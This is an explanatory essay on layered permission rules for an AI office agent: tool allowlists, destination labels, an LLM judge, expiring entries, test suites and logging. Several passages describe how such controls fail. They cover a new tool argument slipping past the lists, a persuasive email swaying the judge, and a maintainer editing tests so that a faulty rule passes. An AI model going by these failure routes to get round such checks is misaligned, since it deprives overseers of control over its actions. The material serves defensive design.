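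The sharing function gets past both lists because save_document keeps its name. The checking program is set up on the assumption that the tool writes only to company storage, so it doesn't check the new argument. According to *SPA* (2026), policies written separately for each tool can be more precise than one uniform rule, but they depend on every entry being correct and complete. In a real case from *SchemaCaps*, a server for automating mobile devices added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. Existing calls can keep working after such an update, so the administrator sees no error. Two packages accounted for 62 of the study's 84 core cases, so a few products may cause most of the problems.

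The new file format doesn't affect the lists of tools. The destination rule still works if the export program passes on the label. If it doesn't, the file looks like ordinary data, as Office documents did when they lost their Mark of the Web. The judge may not be able to read the compressed file, in which case its verdict will be a guess.

All four rules can wrongly block the courier. To correct this with a list of tools, the company would have to permit email to every recipient. With the destination rule, it can add only the courier. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a narrower permission, in which the data owner allows particular records to go to a particular destination. The judge has no information about the contract unless somebody adds it to the instructions. If the judge accepts any claim to be a partner, it will allow transfers that it should block.

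The purpose rule does well in the table, but the table leaves out the mistakes a judge makes even when nothing has changed. Anthropic's tests of auto mode showed that these mistakes can be frequent.

### Combining the rules in layers

The four rules fail in different ways, so the company can combine them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding data labels on top of least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access it needs. For the office agent, that suggests these layers:

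| Layer | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Allowlist of tools and functions | Keeping out anything nobody has examined |
| Rule over destinations | Stopping records from leaving through an approved tool |
| Purpose rule | Judging unclear cases, such as a file without a label or a courier request for too much data |
| Short blocklist | Stopping a tool quickly after somebody discovers a fault in it |

A call goes through only if every layer allows it. A persuasive email might lead the judge to approve a call it should block, but the email can't add a destination to the list.

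The allowlist should cover functions as well as tools. Microsoft's *Connector action control* describes such a system for Power Platform, the company's software for building office apps and automations. A connector links an app to a service. Administrators can allow or block individual actions within a connector and choose whether actions added later are allowed or blocked by default. Blocking them by default would stop a sharing function added as a separate action, but it might not stop a new argument to an existing action.

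Microsoft also sets a default for whole connectors. Under the older policies, it puts unassigned connectors in a "non-business" group, which can't share data with the business group. With a newer rule, administrators list the connectors they allow, and Microsoft blocks all others in apps, automations and agents.

Labels can make the destination rule too strict. If the agent reads one customer record, everything it writes for the rest of the day may carry that record's label, including a price list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion" and describes a standard remedy, a controlled release of specified information. For example, a manager might release a monthly sales total that contains no names. Each release is an exception and needs the same upkeep as any other exception.

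An extra layer helps only if it catches harmful calls that the other layers miss. Suppose the destination rule misses 10% of harmful calls and the judge misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 20% = 2% of harmful calls. If the judge misses every call that the destination rule misses, together they still miss 10%. Extra layers can also block more harmless calls. If the two layers wrongly stop 1% and 2% of these, together they can stop up to 3%.

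### Purpose, owner and references

The written rule might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep customers' personal data from people with no right to see it |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Data | Everything from the customer database, in any format |
| Destinations | Company mail and storage; the courier, for names and addresses only, until the contract ends on 30 June |
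| Tools | Each approved tool's identifier, version and definition |
| Default | Refuse new tools, functions and arguments until somebody has checked them |
| Review | After each relevant release, and every three months |

The purpose helps a later maintainer decide whether the courier is a legitimate exception. Without a stated reason, even an expert may not understand an edit. In the exclusions study, one of the two researchers examined 120 revisions of Sigma rules without their explanatory messages and could not classify 27 of them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also found that only 30.9% of the messages they could match to new exceptions used words that gave a reason, such as "false positive". The true share of explained exceptions may be higher, because some maintainers put the reason in the rule itself.

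The owner's job must include removing entries as well as adding them, because exceptions in malware rules piled up where nobody was responsible for removing them.

References should use identifiers that survive renaming, as ATT&CK's technique numbers do. Less stable references can fail without warning. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that matching two lists of rule versions by position, when one had been filtered, gave the right record only 19.7% of the time, with wrong matches that looked plausible. They matched the records by date or by a unique code instead.

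A version number helps to show what somebody approved, but it isn't enough on its own. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that none of the 72,606 version records it examined in the public MCP registry contained the server's tool definitions. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical requests to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools gave different responses although the recorded server version stayed the same. Some of the differences could have come from changed data rather than a changed program, but the version number wouldn't reveal either.

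A safer method is to store a hash of each tool's name, description and arguments, and to suspend approval if the hash changes. This would catch the new share_with argument, but not a change to the program behind an unchanged definition. The rule should also name the version of MCP. According to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), servers can support old and new versions at the same time, and the standard sets no date for retiring the old ones.

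### Expiry dates and indicator decay

The courier's permission can expire with its contract. Most entries about threats have no such natural end, so somebody has to estimate how long they will stay useful. MISP, a platform on which organisations share signs of attacks, does this with a score that falls over time. Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, give the formula:

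score = base score × (1 − (t ÷ τ)^(1 ÷ δ))

Here t is the time since somebody last saw the threat, τ is the entry's lifetime and δ is its decay speed. With a low δ, the score stays high for most of the lifetime and then drops quickly.

The base score, from 0 to 100, reflects the quality of the information. In an example from MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019), an entry has a rating of 100 for its source's reliability and a second rating of 75. With equal weights, the base score is their average, 87.5.

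Take the hash of a malicious file with a base score of 80, a lifetime of 60 days and a decay speed of 0.3. After 30 days without a sighting, its score is:

80 × (1 − (30 ÷ 60)^(1 ÷ 0.3)) ≈ 72

The score falls to about 42 after 48 days and reaches zero after 60. If an organisation treats scores below 30 as expired, the entry expires after about 52 days. If somebody sees the file on day 50, the score returns to 80 and the decay starts again.

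CIRCL's *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024) explains that the score doesn't change the stored information. Users can leave expired entries out of a search or look them up again later.

The main objection is that an entry may expire while people still need it. Mokaddem and colleagues tested the method on phishing website addresses, using a lifetime of five days. In a two-month simulation, about 40% of the removals came too early, probably in part because they had ignored long-lived addresses when choosing the lifetime. A longer lifetime would reduce early removals but keep more obsolete entries.

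A permission that expires too early does less harm than a block that expires too early, because a stopped delivery usually leads to a complaint and a leak may not. The company should therefore let permissions and exceptions expire automatically, but have someone review each block before it expires.

### Test cases kept with the rule

Test cases record what a rule should do, so that a program can check the rule after every edit. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a good model. It contains 3,728 short messages for testing programs that detect hate speech, divided into 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover different kinds of hate, and 11 cover harmless messages that resemble it, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants".

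The researchers chose the tests by reviewing earlier studies and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations whose work relates to online hate. Five people labelled every message. If fewer than four agreed with a message's intended label, the researchers removed that message and others from the same template.

Testing each kind of message separately reveals weaknesses that an overall score would hide. Perspective, a commercial moderation program, recognised 98.6% of messages that openly expressed hatred of a group, but allowed only 15.6% of messages that quoted hate to condemn it. Another program, SiftNinja, allowed every neutral statement about a group but caught only 7.9% of the openly hateful messages. These results are for the 2020 versions of both programs.

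Most of HateCheck's messages come from templates with a gap for the name of a group. The company could use the template "Send [data] to [recipient] with [tool]". These are some of the expected results:

| Data | Recipient | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's address | Colleague | Allow |
| Customer's address | Stranger | Block |
| Price list | Stranger | Allow |
| Customer's address | Courier | Allow during the contract |
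| Payment details | Courier | Block |

With four kinds of data, five recipients and six tools, the template produces 120 cases. Adding upload_file produces another 20, and the owner doesn't need to make any new decisions because the expected result depends only on the data and the recipient. The company should also add a case for every mistake users report, so that a later edit can't bring it back unnoticed.

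### How tests age

Tests need upkeep too. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages and left out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. *SGHateCheck* (2024) has 28 tests for Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, and 21 each for Malay and Tamil.

The groups that a rule protects can also differ by country. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) had local experts consult national laws before deciding which groups to include. The tests cover people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, for example, but not in Indonesia. The researchers kept 13,579 cases, across four languages, on which three native speakers agreed. The models did worst on the tests based on slang, which is also likely to change quickly.

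*Hatevolution* tested whether models that do well on HateCheck also handle changing language. It ranked 20 models on HateCheck, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and on sentences containing new words. The HateCheck ranking had a correlation of −0.27 with the ranking on Reddit posts and −0.07 with the ranking on new words (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). The uncertainty ranges included zero, so a high rank on HateCheck did not reliably predict a high rank on the other two. Changing language may not be the only reason, because the Reddit posts also differ from HateCheck's short, artificial messages.

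It also found that six of the 20 models changed their verdict in more than 10% of cases when a new word replaced an older one with the same meaning. *HateBench* found that hate speech detectors did worse on text from newer versions of language models.

In the office example, a test that passes only if the agent refuses the courier becomes wrong when the contract starts. Each case should therefore have a date, and the company should report results for recent cases separately, as researchers do when they evaluate malware detectors. Only the owner should be able to change an expected result. Otherwise, a maintainer could make a faulty rule pass by editing the test.

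### Reviews after new releases

The owner should run the tests whenever something the rule depends on has a new release, such as a tool, a file format or the judge's language model. The software that enforces the rule also changes. In February 2025, Microsoft extended its controls over connector actions to triggers, which start an automation when something happens. At first, administrators could manage triggers only through PowerShell. Older policies couldn't have mentioned triggers, so administrators had to decide whether to restrict them.

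Reviewing only after releases misses unannounced changes, and past changes are a poor guide to where the next ones will occur. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days and found that checking mainly the entries that had changed before missed others that had gone out of date. It recommends linking approval to an entry's content and checking all entries periodically. The study didn't observe the tools themselves, so it can't show how often a company should inspect them.

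Expert reviews can fall years behind, as the IETF's did with Unicode, so a program should compare the old and new tool definitions first.

### Removing dead entries

Snyder and colleagues found that most of the EasyList rules they tested never matched anything. Age is still a bad reason to delete a rule, because some of the oldest were the most useful. A rule from September 2010 that looks for "ads" in web addresses matched 748,330 times. Among rules that matched at least once, older ones matched an average of 6.14 times a day, compared with 0.65 for newly added ones.

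Snyder and colleagues tried a shortened list of 3,259 frequently used rules on 10,000 websites. The browser contacted nearly 18,000 more third parties than with the full list, which they attributed to the missing rules. They also tried a compromise in which the browser checked the short list before each request and the other 35,873 rules in the background afterwards. If a background rule matched, the program moved it to the short list. This preserved over 99% of the blocking and let through only 138 requests it should have blocked.

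Websites also contacted about 16,000 more third parties under the compromise than under the full list, which is too many for 138 requests to account for. The websites probably loaded different content in each test, so the shortened list may have done much less harm than the figure of 18,000 suggests.

The study gave every match equal weight, although a rule that rarely matches might stop something especially harmful. In the office example, a block that matches once in five years could prevent the worst leak. The company can move such blocks to a background check that alerts the owner, much as ClamAV still checks its retired signatures. It should delete old permissions completely, because a stranger might buy a former courier's web domain.

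### Finding out which layer decided

With several layers, it can be hard to tell which one blocked a call. An employee who sees only "not allowed" doesn't know whether to ask for a new tool, a new destination or a correction to the judge's instructions. The refusal should therefore name the rule and its owner.

One layer can also hide another's failure. Suppose files in the new format lose their label, but the allowlist still blocks the upload tool. No records leave, so nobody notices that the destination rule has stopped working. If an administrator approves the tool months later, the agent can send the unlabelled files anywhere unless the judge stops it.

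To find such faults, the company should run the test cases through each layer separately. It can do the same with a sample of real calls, recording each layer's verdict even when an earlier layer has already refused the call. Each log entry should include the rule's identifier and version, the verdict and the reason. It should leave out customer data, or the log will become another set of customer records to protect.
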